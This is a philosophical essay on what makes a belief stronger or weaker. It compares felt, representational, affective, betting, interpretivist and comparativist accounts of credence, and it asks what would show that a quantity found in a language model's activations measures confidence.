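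He is cautious about that question. He initially sets thoughts and desires aside because philosophers disagree about whether there is anything it is like to have them. At the end he says only that they may have mental strength, which would explain how an obsessive desire can keep you from thinking about anything else. He does not discuss degrees of belief, and extending his theory to thoughts would not supply them. If you are on a plane and can't stop thinking that you have left the gas on, that thought takes up most of your stream of consciousness, though you know it is very unlikely to be true. Meanwhile, you are certain that the plane has wings, even though you haven't thought about it.

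Mental strength is also the wrong sort of quantity to be a credence. Morales thinks we can say that a toothache is stronger than a headache but probably can't meaningfully say that it is twice as strong. A credence of 0.8 is twice a credence of 0.4, so a feeling of conviction that worked like pain could rank your beliefs but couldn't supply credences.

Mental strength can still affect how confident you should be. Morales points out that you have less reason to trust a weak visual experience than a strong one. But the strength of the experience is then part of your evidence, and a weak experience can support a firm belief. For example, you may be quite certain at the optician's that the bottom row of letters looks faint.

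### A belief box with strengths

An intensity property need not be a feeling. Many philosophers think that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right part in reasoning and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* illustrates this with a robot that stores a sentence in machine language meaning "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When asked what water consists of, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it to work out an answer. Philosophers say, figuratively, that such a sentence is in the robot's "belief box". Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, thought that people also store sentences, in an inborn language of thought.

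So far nothing in the box comes in degrees. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) opens with the difficulty that a representation seems to be either present in the mind or absent, whereas belief is continuous. An obvious solution is to store a strength with each sentence. The robot might store the sentence about water with a strength of 0.99 and "the museum is open on Mondays" with a strength of 0.6. The second sentence contains nothing about probability, so the 0.6 belongs to the robot's attitude.

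Schwitzgebel objects that this would require far too many representations. Even without strengths, people seem to believe more things than they could store. You believe that there are fewer than 10 planets, fewer than 11, fewer than 12 and so on, and you surely don't have a stored sentence for each. You also have no settled opinion about whether the number of pigeons in Paris is even, or whether your dentist has ever been to Peru. If that means believing these claims with middling strength, you need a stored sentence for each, and for every other claim on which you have no opinion.

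Rowbottom, in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, replies that strengths require no new sentences. You can use the same representation to believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement about it, and strengths only divide up these attitudes more finely. In the simplest version, a strength above 0.5 is belief, below 0.5 is disbelief, and exactly 0.5 is suspended judgement. Rowbottom recognises that this is too crude. You might suspend judgement about whether a fair coin will land heads on its first toss, whether it will on its second, and whether it will on both. But the probability of two heads is 0.25, so the simple version counts you as disbelieving that both tosses will land heads. He suggests that thresholds that vary with the context might solve the problem. Alternatively, belief and degree of belief could be two attitudes to the same representation, just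 as you can both fear and believe that a storm is coming.

This still leaves the pigeons, because until someone raises the question you probably have no representation of the claim at all.

### Strengths that form when a question comes up

Half of 888,888,888,888 is 444,444,444,444. You presumably believe this now, but a minute ago you had no representation of either number. You were only disposed to form the belief if you considered the question. Rowbottom builds his own theory, *dispositional representationalism*, on dispositions of this kind.

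Suppose someone asks Maria whether the pharmacy in the next village is open on Sundays. She has never considered this, so she has no representation of the claim and no active degree of belief in it. But she is disposed to form the representation and give it a certain strength based on what she knows. The question triggers both dispositions. She remembers that the village is small but full of tourists, and arrives at a strength of 0.7. This is now an *active* degree of belief, which does require a representation, and it leads her to phone first and then drive over. When she turns to other things, it becomes inactive. Rowbottom leaves open whether she then stores the strength with the sentence or only keeps a disposition to arrive at 0.7 again.

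Maria's confidence would fall to 0.2 if she learned that Sunday was a public holiday, and rise to 0.95 if she saw a customer walk out. A critic could say that she must also store a conditional strength for every piece of evidence she might come across. Rowbottom answers that she need not store any of them, or even have thought about public holidays, as long as her confidence would change in these ways.

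I think this answers the pigeon objection, but it gives an intensity property a smaller role. Most of the time, Maria's confidence about the pharmacy is just a fact about how she would respond if the question came up. She has an active strength that could cause her to act only while she is considering the question, and Rowbottom says very little about what makes that strength 0.7 rather than 0.4.

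Rowbottom also suspects that some beliefs have no strength at all. A fencer might believe that a blade is coming from the left, and parry, without having any degree of belief about it. He tentatively suggests that people have two connected systems, one for beliefs and one for degrees of belief. Beliefs involve a kind of commitment, since we reason from them as premises and are slow to reconsider them, but a high degree of belief need not involve that commitment.

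### What makes a number a strength of belief

Schwitzgebel's other objection is about causes and effects. Roughly, the belief that a cow is there is the one that a cow's presence normally causes. What, then, normally causes a belief of strength 0.4 that a cow is there, and what does that belief make people do?

Rowbottom imagines looking at an animal lying in a distant field. You can see that it is either a cow or a bull, but you can't see whether it has an udder. Your evidence might then cause you to believe with a strength of 0.4 that it is a cow. He adds that full beliefs often need to be explained by evidence too. Pythagoras's theorem could not have been false, so its truth does little to explain why someone believes it. The person's evidence is a better explanation, and evidence can be stronger or weaker.

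A strength of 0.4 would have many effects. You would gladly pay 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the animal is not a cow, because the bet is worth 60 cents to you. If you needed a cow in a hurry, you would look in another field. Strengths also guide plans that are never carried out, as when a chess player prepares replies to the moves she thinks most likely and her opponent plays something else.

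These examples show what a strength of 0.4 does in someone who has one, but not why a number stored next to a sentence should do any of it. Suppose we open up the robot and find 0.6 next to "the museum is open on Mondays". The number might be the robot's confidence, but it might also record how much its owner likes museums. To find out, we would have to check whether evidence about opening hours changes the number and whether the robot uses it to decide if the trip is worth making. So the answer to Schwitzgebel is that the number counts as a strength of belief because of its causes and effects. The number is a real feature of the robot and explains what the robot does, but it is not a strength of belief independently of those causes and effects, whereas the heat of the pan is independent of the burn.

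### Confidence as something like an emotion

In *I Hear You Feel Confident*, Bricker (2022) argues that credence combines a representation of the claim with an *affective* component, which is like the feeling in an emotion. Plain belief has only the representation. On this view, being confident that there are three bananas on your desk involves a feeling that merely believing it does not.

Bricker's evidence comes from how people work out what others think. If Lucy has a clear view of a table with three bananas on it, you can tell from what she sees that she believes there are three, but you listen to her to tell how confident she is. Jiang and Pell found in experiments that speakers' pitch tends to fall when they are confident and rise when they are not, and that listeners quickly and accurately judge confidence from the voice alone, to some extent even when the speech is meaningless. Brain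 damage that makes it harder to hear emotion in a voice also tends to make it harder to hear confidence. Emotions are hard to infer from their causes, because someone who gets water spilled on them might be annoyed, angry or amused. So we usually read emotions from their effects, such as tone of voice, and Bricker thinks we read confidence the same way.

The contrast depends a good deal on the examples. If Lucy only glimpsed the table through frosted glass, you would expect her to be unsure how many bananas there were, even without hearing her speak. You would infer her confidence from what she could see, just as you infer her belief. Bricker allows that the cues overlap and that the ways we track minds could give us a wrong picture of what minds are like, so he adds evidence from language and introspection. We say that someone "feels confident" or "sounds confident", but English has no such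 phrase for simply believing something. A student can also sensibly say that she isn't feeling especially confident but does think, intellectually, that she will do well in the exam.

I think the student's remark supports the opposite view. Suppose she would bet heavily on doing well and has already booked a holiday for the week of the resits. We would naturally say that she has a high credence and is nervous. If her credence were partly the feeling she lacks, we would hesitate to say this.

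Another problem is that a stronger feeling may not mean a higher credence. Bricker suggests that the feeling grows stronger as a person approaches either maximal or minimal confidence. A student who is sure she will fail would then have as strong a feeling as one who is sure she will pass, and a student who is evenly divided would have hardly any. Something else would have to distinguish the feeling that goes with a credence of 0.05 from the one that goes with 0.95. Presumably the first is a feeling of doubt and the second a feeling of conviction.

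### The floor beside the bed

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey objected that the beliefs we hold most strongly often come with practically no feeling, because nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. Examples are the belief that 2 + 3 = 5 and your belief, when you get out of bed, that the floor will hold you. Ramsey therefore looked for strength of belief in what people are prepared to do rather than in what they feel.

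Brown could say that your conviction about the floor is cool. But if a cool conviction is a weak feeling, then you are only weakly convinced that the floor will hold, which is false. If it is instead a strong feeling that you no longer notice, like the hum of a fridge, Brown can keep the view but loses the evidence for it, since the reason for believing in felt conviction was that people seem to notice it. Jacquette's sense of urgency has a similar problem, because you feel almost no urgency about the floor even though you are convinced it will hold. The objection doesn't apply to Morales, who never claims that confidence is mental strength, but it is a good reason not to extend his theory that way.

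Bricker answers the objection by saying that people may sometimes be unable to introspect the affective component of a credence. Some psychologists and philosophers accept that people can't detect some of their own emotions. This answer might be right, but we would then need another way to tell that a hidden component is affective. We could look for the changes in voice or pulse that go with other emotions, but someone who mentions that the floor is solid may show none of them.

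The floor is not a problem for a stored strength, because the strength can be 0.999 without anyone feeling it. Rowbottom quotes Ramsey to support the view that people can have degrees of belief without being aware of them.

### Two agents who act alike

Suppose Nora and Otto are wondering whether the nine o'clock train will run. Each would pay up to 80 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it does. Each plans to catch it but looks up the bus times in case it doesn't run. When they hear that there may be a strike, each will now pay only 30 cents. Suppose also that they match in this way in every situation, actual or possible, and about every subject, and differ only in the property that is supposed to make beliefs strong.

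The first candidate for that property is a feeling. Nora has a strong feeling of conviction about the train and Otto has none. Yet they clearly seem equally confident, and you could ask either of them whether to rely on the train. Conversely, if they felt equally convinced but Nora would pay 80 cents and Otto would pay 30, we would say that Nora was more confident. So the feeling seems neither necessary nor sufficient.

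Pain, unlike confidence, seems to require a feeling. If Otto groaned and reached for the aspirin just as Nora did but felt nothing, most of us would deny that he was in pain. This may be why Morales's theory is much more plausible for pain than a similar theory would be for belief. Pain matters mostly because of how it feels, but the main importance of confidence is in what it leads people to rely on.

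The affective account gives a similar result, although Bricker might deny that the case is possible. He sees no reason why a graded emotional state couldn't guide action as credences do, and if it does, people who differ in it will eventually act differently. But we can suppose that an unemotional state guides Otto's actions in the same way. It would be odd to insist that he is then less confident about the train, or has no confidence at all.

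The case is less clear when the property is a stored strength. Suppose Nora stores a sentence about the train with the number 0.8 next to it. Otto stores no such number, but when he imagines a thousand mornings, the train arrives in 800 of them. Again they seem equally confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example about belief. An alien called Rudolfo comes to Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like the people around him. We would naturally say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we have no idea what is inside his head. A representationalist could say that Otto's 800 mornings are another way of storing a strength. That is reasonable, but it means that anything that has the right effects counts as a stored strength.

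There may still be limits on what can be inside an agent that has confidence. If Otto had only an enormous table listing what to do in every possible situation, many people would doubt that he was confident of anything. The thought experiment also assumes we know that the two agents match in every possible case, which nobody could check. Two systems that behave alike in ten thousand tests may behave differently in the next one, and their internal workings are some of the best evidence about whether they will.

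### What an AI system would have to have

The representational account requires only a quantity that accompanies the model's representation of a claim and functions as a strength. The model would not need to feel anything or, if Rowbottom is right, to store a value in its weights for every claim. But researchers who found a promising quantity in the model's activations would have to show that it was a strength and not, say, a measure of how often the topic comes up in text.

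The affective account has a stronger requirement, a state like an emotion about the claim. Bricker's own evidence would be of little use here, because a model that produces speech can learn from recordings that pitch falls in confident statements. Listeners would then hear confidence in its voice whether or not it had any. If emotions can be unconscious, a model might have an affective component without feeling anything, but someone would first have to explain what makes a network state affective rather than merely graded.

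The felt account requires the model to be conscious and its experience to vary with its confidence. The model's words alone cannot establish this, because they could be mimicry. Developers can also train a model to describe feelings or to deny having them without changing what, if anything, it feels.

Activations would not be enough to show felt conviction either. Suppose researchers found a quantity that rose and fell with the model's chance of being right, and showed that changing it changed what the model said and did. That would be good evidence of an internal scale, but Otto could have such a quantity and feel no conviction. In pain research, brain activity can be evidence of what people feel because researchers can compare it with people's ratings, which they have good reason to trust. Morales cites studies in which attending to a painful stimulus raised both people's ratings of the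 pain and the activity of brain areas that encode its strength. A language model's ratings would be more of its own words, so researchers would not have the same reason to trust them.

A theory of consciousness might help determine whether a model feels convinced. According to the higher-order theories that Brown discusses, a state is conscious when the system is aware, in a suitable way, of being in it. Someone who accepted such a theory could search a model's activations for states that represent the model's own confidence. Finding them would show that the model felt convinced only if the theory is true, which can't be determined from the activations.

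## Accounts on which strength is what a state does

If Nora and Otto are equally confident about the train although they differ inside, the simplest explanation is that confidence consists in what they share: how evidence changes their opinions, and what those opinions lead them to do. This explanation is *functionalist*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its role in a system, that is, its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. On a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that injuries tend to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire for the state to end, and wincing. If nerve cells play this role in people and silicon chips play it in an android, both people and the android can be in pain.

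Earlier, behaviourists had tried to do without inner states by equating beliefs with dispositions to behave. They never managed to say which behaviour goes with which belief. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Gene believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. A belief leads to a particular action only in combination with desires and other beliefs. Functionalists therefore characterise all these states together, each by its relations to the senses, to behaviour and to the other states.

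A *functionalist account* of strength applies the same idea to degrees. Roughly, to be more confident that a shop is open is to accept worse odds on it, be less inclined to phone first, and need more contrary evidence before turning back. Suppose Ben's credence that the shop is open is 0.99 and Cara's is 0.7. A passer-by tells them it is shut, and passers-by are four times as likely to say this when it is shut as when it is open. By Bayes' rule, Ben's credence falls to about 0.96 and he keeps walking, while Cara's falls to about 0.37 and she goes home. The functionalist identifies the strength of a belief with the whole pattern of such effects, not with any single one, because equal credences can differ in how easily evidence shifts them, as in the example of the two coins, and someone who hates the telephone won't phone first however unsure she is.

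Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, which he put vaguely as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Elliott (2019) argues in *Betting against the Zen Monk* that Ramsey never equated beliefs with choices or preferences. On his reading, beliefs help cause preferences, and a belief's strength is how much it contributes to them.

### Seventy cents for a dollar

Ramsey thought that the traditional way of measuring a belief, which is to offer a bet and see what odds the person will take, was fundamentally sound. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and the price is 70 cents. If you buy it, you gain 30 cents if it rains and lose 70 cents if it stays dry. With a credence of *x* in rain, your expected gain in dollars is

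$$0.30x - 0.70(1 - x) = x - 0.70$$

Buying the ticket for 70 cents is worthwhile if *x* is above 0.7, and selling it for 70 cents is worthwhile if *x* is below 0.7. So if you would be equally happy to buy or sell at that price, your credence is 0.7.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti turned this measure into a definition, on which your degree of belief in a claim is your *betting rate* for it. That rate is the price of a bet on the claim divided by the prize, provided that you would take either side of the bet and that the ratio stays the same for other prizes. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) notes that de Finetti wavered between this definition and the weaker view that betting rates only measure degrees of belief.

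The definition is attractive largely because it explains why credences should obey the rules of probability. In an example from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, your credence is 0.4 that Spain will win a tournament, 0.2 that Brazil will, and 0.5 that one of the two will. You would then pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Spain wins and 20 cents for the same kind of ticket on Brazil, and you would sell one on "Spain or Brazil" for 50 cents. You have spent 60 cents and received 50. If either team wins, you collect a dollar and pay one out, and otherwise no more money changes hands, so you lose ten cents whatever happens. If confidence were a feeling, it would be hard to see what is wrong with these numbers, since there is no obvious reason why conviction about "Spain or Brazil" should be exactly as intense as the other two convictions added together.

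### What else goes into the price

However, people do not value money in proportion to its amount. A thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and in the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of a sum grows with its logarithm. In one of the textbook's exercises, you own one pound, your credence in rain is 0.5, and a ticket that pays a pound if it rains costs 40 pence. If you buy it, you will have £1.60 if it rains and 60 pence if it doesn't. Although you would gain ten pence on average, you should refuse, because on Bernoulli's scale the possible gain is about 0.47 and the equally likely loss is about 0.51. Someone who assumed that you valued money in proportion to its amount would wrongly infer from your refusal that your credence was below 0.4.

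The error can also go the other way. Suppose you are at a bus stop in the rain with £1.50, and the fare is £1.70. A stranger offers to take your £1.50, toss a coin, and give you £1.70 if it lands heads. You may well accept, because £1.50 won't get you home. Your credence in heads is 0.5, but inferring it from the bet would give at least 0.88 (£1.50 divided by £1.70).

Ramsey's solution was to measure bets by how much the person values the prizes, and he showed how to measure this first. Suppose Dana prefers a day at the beach to a day at home, and doesn't care which of them goes with heads if a coin is to decide. Then her credence in heads is 0.5. If she would be just as happy to go to the cinema as to toss the coin for the beach or home, the cinema is halfway between them in value. Call home 0, the beach 1 and the cinema 0.5. Another toss, for the beach or the cinema, might show that a picnic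 is worth 0.75. Now offer her the beach if the train runs and a day at home if it doesn't. If she values this offer exactly as much as the picnic, her credence that the train will run is 0.75, by what Elliott calls the betting formula:

$$P(p) = \frac{U(\text{bet}) - U(\text{losing prize})}{U(\text{winning prize}) - U(\text{losing prize})}$$

This deals with money but not with attitudes to gambling. Ramsey recognised that people may be especially eager or reluctant to bet because they enjoy or dislike the excitement. A strict Methodist who refuses every ticket at any price has no betting rate, but she still has opinions about the weather.

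### When the offer changes the belief

Rabinowicz and Eriksson think there is a deeper problem, which would remain even if people valued each extra dollar equally and had no feelings about gambling. A bet shows how confident you would be if you were offered it, which may differ from how confident you are now. They call this *interference*. Ramsey had noticed it too, and compared it to measuring an electric field with a charge that disturbs the field.

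Suppose your credence that the home team will win tonight is 0.8, and a stranger offers to sell you a dollar ticket on the team for 70 cents. You suspect that he has heard something. You think there is a 90 per cent chance that he would make this offer if the team is going to lose, but only a 30 per cent chance if it is going to win. Your credence after the offer should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.57$$

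So you refuse, and the betting measure puts your credence below 0.7, although your credence was 0.8 until he spoke. If he had asked to buy such a ticket from you instead, your credence might have gone up. So there may be no price at which you would both buy and sell, and therefore no betting rate.

In that example the offer is evidence about the match. In others, the bet affects what happens. You may be nearly certain that you will fall asleep tonight, but less certain that you would if a hundred dollars depended on it, because you might lie awake trying. Rabinowicz and Eriksson arrive at a rule that covers both kinds of case. You should buy the bet on *A*, very roughly, only if

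$$\frac{\text{price}}{\text{prize}} \le P(A \text{ would be true if you bet} \mid \text{you have the chance to bet})$$

The right-hand side equals your present credence in *A* only if neither the chance to bet nor the bet itself affects *A*.

Bets on your own actions cause the most serious problem for the betting measure of credence. Suppose you can pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if you skip breakfast tomorrow. Thirty cents is not worth going hungry for, so you refuse. If the price is 70,000 dollars and the prize is 100,000, you buy the ticket (assuming you have the money) and skip breakfast. The ratio of price to prize is 0.7 both times, so it can't be what decides whether you buy. Some defenders of the betting measure accept that people have no credences about a choice they are currently making. But the argument applies to everything you might do in the future, and you surely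 have some credence that you will skip breakfast one day next month.

One could treat bets as an imperfect instrument for measuring confidence, like a thermometer that works only within a certain range of temperatures. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that bets have no range in which they work reliably, because a well-informed stranger could offer a bet on any subject. One could also reply that your disposition to pay 80 cents is real but vanishes when anyone tests it. Philosophers' stock example is a wire that would conduct electricity, except that a circuit-breaker cuts in whenever a conductor touches it. This seems fine for the occasional wire, but it is less convincing if the disposition that is supposed to be your confidence regularly disappears when you have a chance to act on it.

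The paper retains functionalism. It suggests that beliefs are inner states that come in degrees and have two functions, tracking the truth and guiding behaviour. On this view, betting is one of a belief's many effects, and it often results from several beliefs together.

### Making sense of the whole pattern

According to *interpretivism*, the right credences to attribute to a person are the ones that, together with the right desires, make the best sense of everything she does, so no single kind of choice has to reveal a credence. Elliott quotes Patrick Maher, who calls attributions of credence "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On Maher's version, an attribution is correct if it belongs to an interpretation that makes good enough sense of the person's preferences, and better sense than any rival.

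Gene's choices show how this might work. Suppose carrying an umbrella is one unit of bother for him. Leaving it at home makes sense if his credence in rain is 0.1 and getting wet would be 8 units of bother, because 0.1 × 8 is less than 1. It makes just as much sense if his credence is 0.7 and getting wet would be only 1 unit. But he also takes in his washing, which is one unit of bother and saves him 4 if it rains, so his credence must be above 0.25. He won't spend 8 units on a marquee that would save him a loss of 10 if it rained on his garden party, so his credence must be below 0.8. Only the second interpretation, with a credence of 0.7, fits all three choices.

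The calculation assumes we already know how much Gene minds wet washing, but an interpreter would have to infer that from the same behaviour. David Lewis therefore used two principles. *Rationalisation* favours credences and desires that make a person's choices reasonable, including those she would make if she learned something new. *Charity* favours attitudes that make sense given the life she has led. If Gene has just heard a gloomy forecast and nobody likes rewashing shirts, charity supports the second interpretation as well.

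Interpretivism also handles the objections to betting better. The Methodist buys no tickets, but she still packs for the weather she expects. If you had already booked a table for the victory dinner when the stranger arrived, then on the best interpretation your credence was 0.8 before his offer and 0.57 after it. But this flexibility also means that two interpretations may fit equally well. An interpretivist then has to say that there is no fact about which is right, or find another ground for choosing.

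### From "more confident" to a number

*Comparativism* takes comparisons such as "more confident that it will rain than that it will snow" as basic and derives numerical degrees of confidence from them. This requires a *representation theorem*, a proof that if someone's comparisons meet certain conditions, there are probabilities that match them. The probabilities match if they are higher wherever she is more confident and equal wherever she is equally confident.

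Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, illustrates this with a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors. You are more confident in door A than in door B, and in door B than in door C. If you have no further opinions, no probabilities match your attitudes, because probabilities would also settle whether A is more likely than "B or C", and you have no view about that. Now suppose you are less confident in A than in "B or C", and your comparisons are consistent, so that being more confident in A than in B, you are also more confident in "A or C" than in "B or C". You then have a complete ranking, and both of the following sets of probabilities match it.

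| The car is behind | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B or C | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A or C | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| A or B | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both columns increase from top to bottom and obey the rules of probability, so the ranking does not settle whether your credence in door A is 0.40 or 0.45. For a finite number of claims, the theorem's conditions guarantee only that at least one set of credences matches the ranking. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists these conditions but states the theorem as though there were always exactly one such set.

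Sometimes a small ranking does give unique numbers. If you are equally confident in all three doors, each must get a third. Otherwise you need more things to compare. If the ranking also includes a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and you are equally confident in each ticket, every ticket must have a probability of 0.001. If you are exactly as confident in door A as you are that one of the first 400 tickets will win, your credence in door A is 0.4, and the second column is wrong. If your confidence lies between 400 tickets and 401, your credence is between 0.400 and 0.401, and a larger lottery would narrow that range. To get a unique number for every claim, the statistician Leonard Savage required in effect that the ranking cover uncountably many possibilities, with none too small to divide again. No person has compared that many things. Elliott quotes James Joyce as saying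 that unique numbers of this kind come from "mostly smoke and mirrors".

The conditions for having any numbers at all are also demanding. De Finetti guessed that five fairly simple conditions would be enough, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that another is needed. It is so complicated that it is hard to believe everyone with opinions must satisfy it. *'Ramseyfying' Probabilistic Comparativism* (Elliott 2020) works out a version of comparativism with weaker conditions, inspired by a suggestion of Ramsey's.

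Another difficulty is that each ranking belongs to one person. Two contestants could rank the doors identically even though one has a credence of 0.40 in door A and the other has 0.45, and it seems to make sense to call the second more confident in door A. Elliott argues that comparativism can't explain such comparisons, and that we should think of confidence as a quantity without units, like a proportion.

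Comparativists disagree about functionalism. De Finetti and Savage took being more confident in *X* than in *Y* to be, roughly, preferring a dollar bet on *X* to a dollar bet on *Y*. This avoids the problem about the value of money, since the prizes are the same. Richard Jeffrey and Joyce take being more confident to be a judgement that helps to explain the preference. On their view, what a state does may reveal which of two beliefs is stronger, but doesn't make it stronger.

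### The monk across the valley from Everest

In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek examined the leading attempts to define degrees of belief by bets or preferences, including de Finetti's, Ramsey's, Lewis's and Maher's, and concluded that they all fail. Their best-known example is a Zen monk who looks across a valley at Mount Everest. He is confident that it is Everest and not K2, but he is "indifferent among all things", so he won't bet because he doesn't care whether he wins. The betting formula gives zero divided by zero, since winning and losing have the same value for him. An interpreter finds no preferences in the monk to make sense of, and a comparativist of de Finetti's kind finds that he doesn't prefer any bet to another. If such a monk is possible, having a credence can't be the same as having particular preferences.

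Elliott thinks ordinary preferences can leave credences open too, so it misses the point to object that nobody could be so indifferent and that the monk would surely rather not be kicked in the shins. In the game show, someone who cares a great deal about money could rank the dollar bets in the order the table gives, and those preferences would not show which column was hers.

Elliott's own answer is to look at what the monk would prefer if he had desires. Two monks, Zee and Zed, could both care about nothing and still have different credences that the mountain is Everest, say 0.9 and 0.6. If both came to want money while their beliefs stayed the same, Zee would pay up to 90 cents for a dollar bet on Everest and Zed up to 60. Elliott also describes a robot, Robo, with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. The preferences that a state of the belief compartment produces depend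 on the state of the desire compartment. Elliott argues that on any decision theory much like the standard one, two different sets of credences would produce different preferences with at least one possible set of desires. So each state of the belief compartment matches at most one set of credences, even when Robo currently wants nothing.

This seems a good answer, but it depends on holding the monk's beliefs fixed while changing his desires. In practice, a monk who came to want money might also change his mind about mountains. The thought experiment therefore requires something inside the monk that can stay the same, and a list of his actual choices doesn't identify it.

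Functionalists can also appeal to effects other than preferences. Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that beliefs affect emotions and reasoning, and that confidence can calm a learner driver and so help him pass his test. The monk may not care what he is looking at, but he would presumably be surprised if a guide told him that it was K2. He would also infer that he was in the Himalayas. If we took this away too, so that nothing surprised him, he drew no conclusions and no evidence affected him, it would be very hard to see why anyone should think he was 90 per cent confident of anything.

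### Does a primitive notion bring intensity back?

Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief should be a *primitive* concept, one that a theory of rational belief and choice uses without defining it in other terms. The textbook's comparison with mass illustrates what this could mean. We measure an object's mass by its effect on a balance, but the object would have that mass even if there were no balances. A primitivist can likewise treat bets as evidence of credences without thinking that credences consist in bets.

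The monk example shows that certain definitions of credence fail, but not that credence is distinct from all its causes and effects, so it doesn't support a return to the intensity property. Elliott distinguishes analyzing a concept from discovering what something is. People had a concept of water long before anyone discovered that it is H2O, and nobody could have found this out by reflecting on the concept. In the same way, credences might turn out to be states with a certain role even if the concept of a credence can't be defined.

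If a primitivist says that Nora and Otto could differ in confidence even though they would choose, infer and feel the same things in every possible situation, then the view is committed to an intensity property whose effects are only symptoms of it. A primitivist who denies this has only declined to define confidence. The case of the monk doesn't require such a difference to be possible, since he and an ordinary tourist would differ in countless ways. Eriksson's later work with Rabinowicz ends with a functionalist proposal, which suggests that she would not accept the possibility.

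A primitivist still has to explain what makes your credence in rain 0.2 rather than 0.3, and simply calling credence primitive doesn't explain this. The textbook suggests taking the comparison "more confident than" as primitive instead, but that leads back to the difficulties about unique numbers.

### A table of canned responses

The monk has confidence without the usual behaviour. Functionalists have more trouble with the opposite case, the enormous table that would make many people doubt whether Otto was confident of anything. A machine running on such a table would have a row for every series of remarks and events it might encounter, and each row would contain a response that someone wrote in advance. After a forecast of rain, the row for an offer at 65 cents reads "buy" and the one for 75 cents reads "refuse". Other rows make the machine say "probably", recommend an umbrella or ask for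 a second forecast. The philosopher Ned Block made such a machine famous in 1981, as an objection to the idea that sensible conversation proves intelligence. If 1,000 different things can happen at each step, ten steps already require 10<sup>30</sup> rows, so nobody will build the machine, but it would behave exactly like something with a credence of 0.7 in rain.

De Finetti has no way to exclude the machine, because it has a betting rate. Maher can't easily exclude it either. Interpreting the machine as having a credence of 0.7 makes excellent sense of its choices, so to exclude it he would have to add that an interpretation must also fit what happens inside the machine. A comparativist who defines comparisons by preferences has the same problem. All three could consistently say that the machine really is 70 per cent confident, but it is hard to believe that of a list.

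The early *machine-state functionalists* required inner states, but this does not exclude the table. They took a mind to be a system that follows instructions of the form "if you are in this state and receive this input, produce this output and go into that state". The table fits this description because it has to keep its place, which is an inner state, and each input moves it to a new place. A machine-state functionalist could insist that a believer must follow the same instructions that people follow, but this would probably also exclude Martians and any computer that reasons in its own way. *Psychofunctionalists*, who take the roles of mental states from scientific psychology, can exclude the table more easily, since people do not seem to look up their opinions in lists. They too risk excluding Martians and such computers if they build too much of human psychology into the roles.

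A better condition is that a single part of the system must play the credence's role wherever the credence matters. This part should change when relevant evidence arrives, stay the same when only the system's desires change, and contribute to the bets, the decision about the umbrella and the second forecast. Robo meets this condition, although Elliott designed him for a different purpose. Robo's belief compartment can stay the same while his desires change, and any change in it can affect everything he does. Otto also meets the condition if the same thousand imagined mornings guide both his bets and his travel plans.

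The table fails. If someone changes the row for the 65-cent offer to "refuse", the machine will turn down that ticket but go on recommending umbrellas as before. To make it less confident of rain, a programmer would have to rewrite every row in which rain matters, one at a time, and she would have to go through the rows again to make it care less about getting wet. Calling the collection of all the rows that suit a credence of 0.7 the credence doesn't help, because the rows have nothing else in common and the collection doesn't explain why any row has the entry it does.

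Functionalists who adopt this condition have to look inside a system before they credit it with degrees of confidence. They don't need an intensity property, because the part could be a number, a chemical or a set of imagined mornings, as long as it plays this role. The condition is also useful for machines that someone could build. A table with 10<sup>30</sup> rows is impossible, but 50 rows are enough to pass a test with 50 questions. The condition doesn't settle how widely the system has to use the same part. A system might rely on one quantity when it bets on rain and on another, only loosely connected to the first, when it recommends umbrellas. If the first is 0.7 and the second is 0.4, it isn't clear that the system has a single degree of confidence.

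## What would make an inner quantity a scale of confidence

Suppose researchers find a quantity inside a language model that tends to be higher when the model's answer is right. It might be the model's confidence, but many other things correlate with being right. For example, if the model does better on short questions than on long ones, any trace of question length in its activations will also predict which answers are right.

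### What a probe can find

Researchers usually look for such quantities with a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict something from another model's activations. They might record the activations at the end of each of ten thousand answers, label the answers right or wrong, and fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The probe receives only the activations, not the question itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

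A model's activations contain much information unrelated to confidence. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 short questions right but only 50 out of 100 long ones. A probe that detected only question length would have an AUROC of about 0.74, counting ties as half a win, and would look like a fairly good measure of confidence. If we compared only questions of the same length, its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

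That check works only if someone thinks of length. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a case in which a similar problem went unnoticed. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, and the probes did very well. The training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, roughly chance. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

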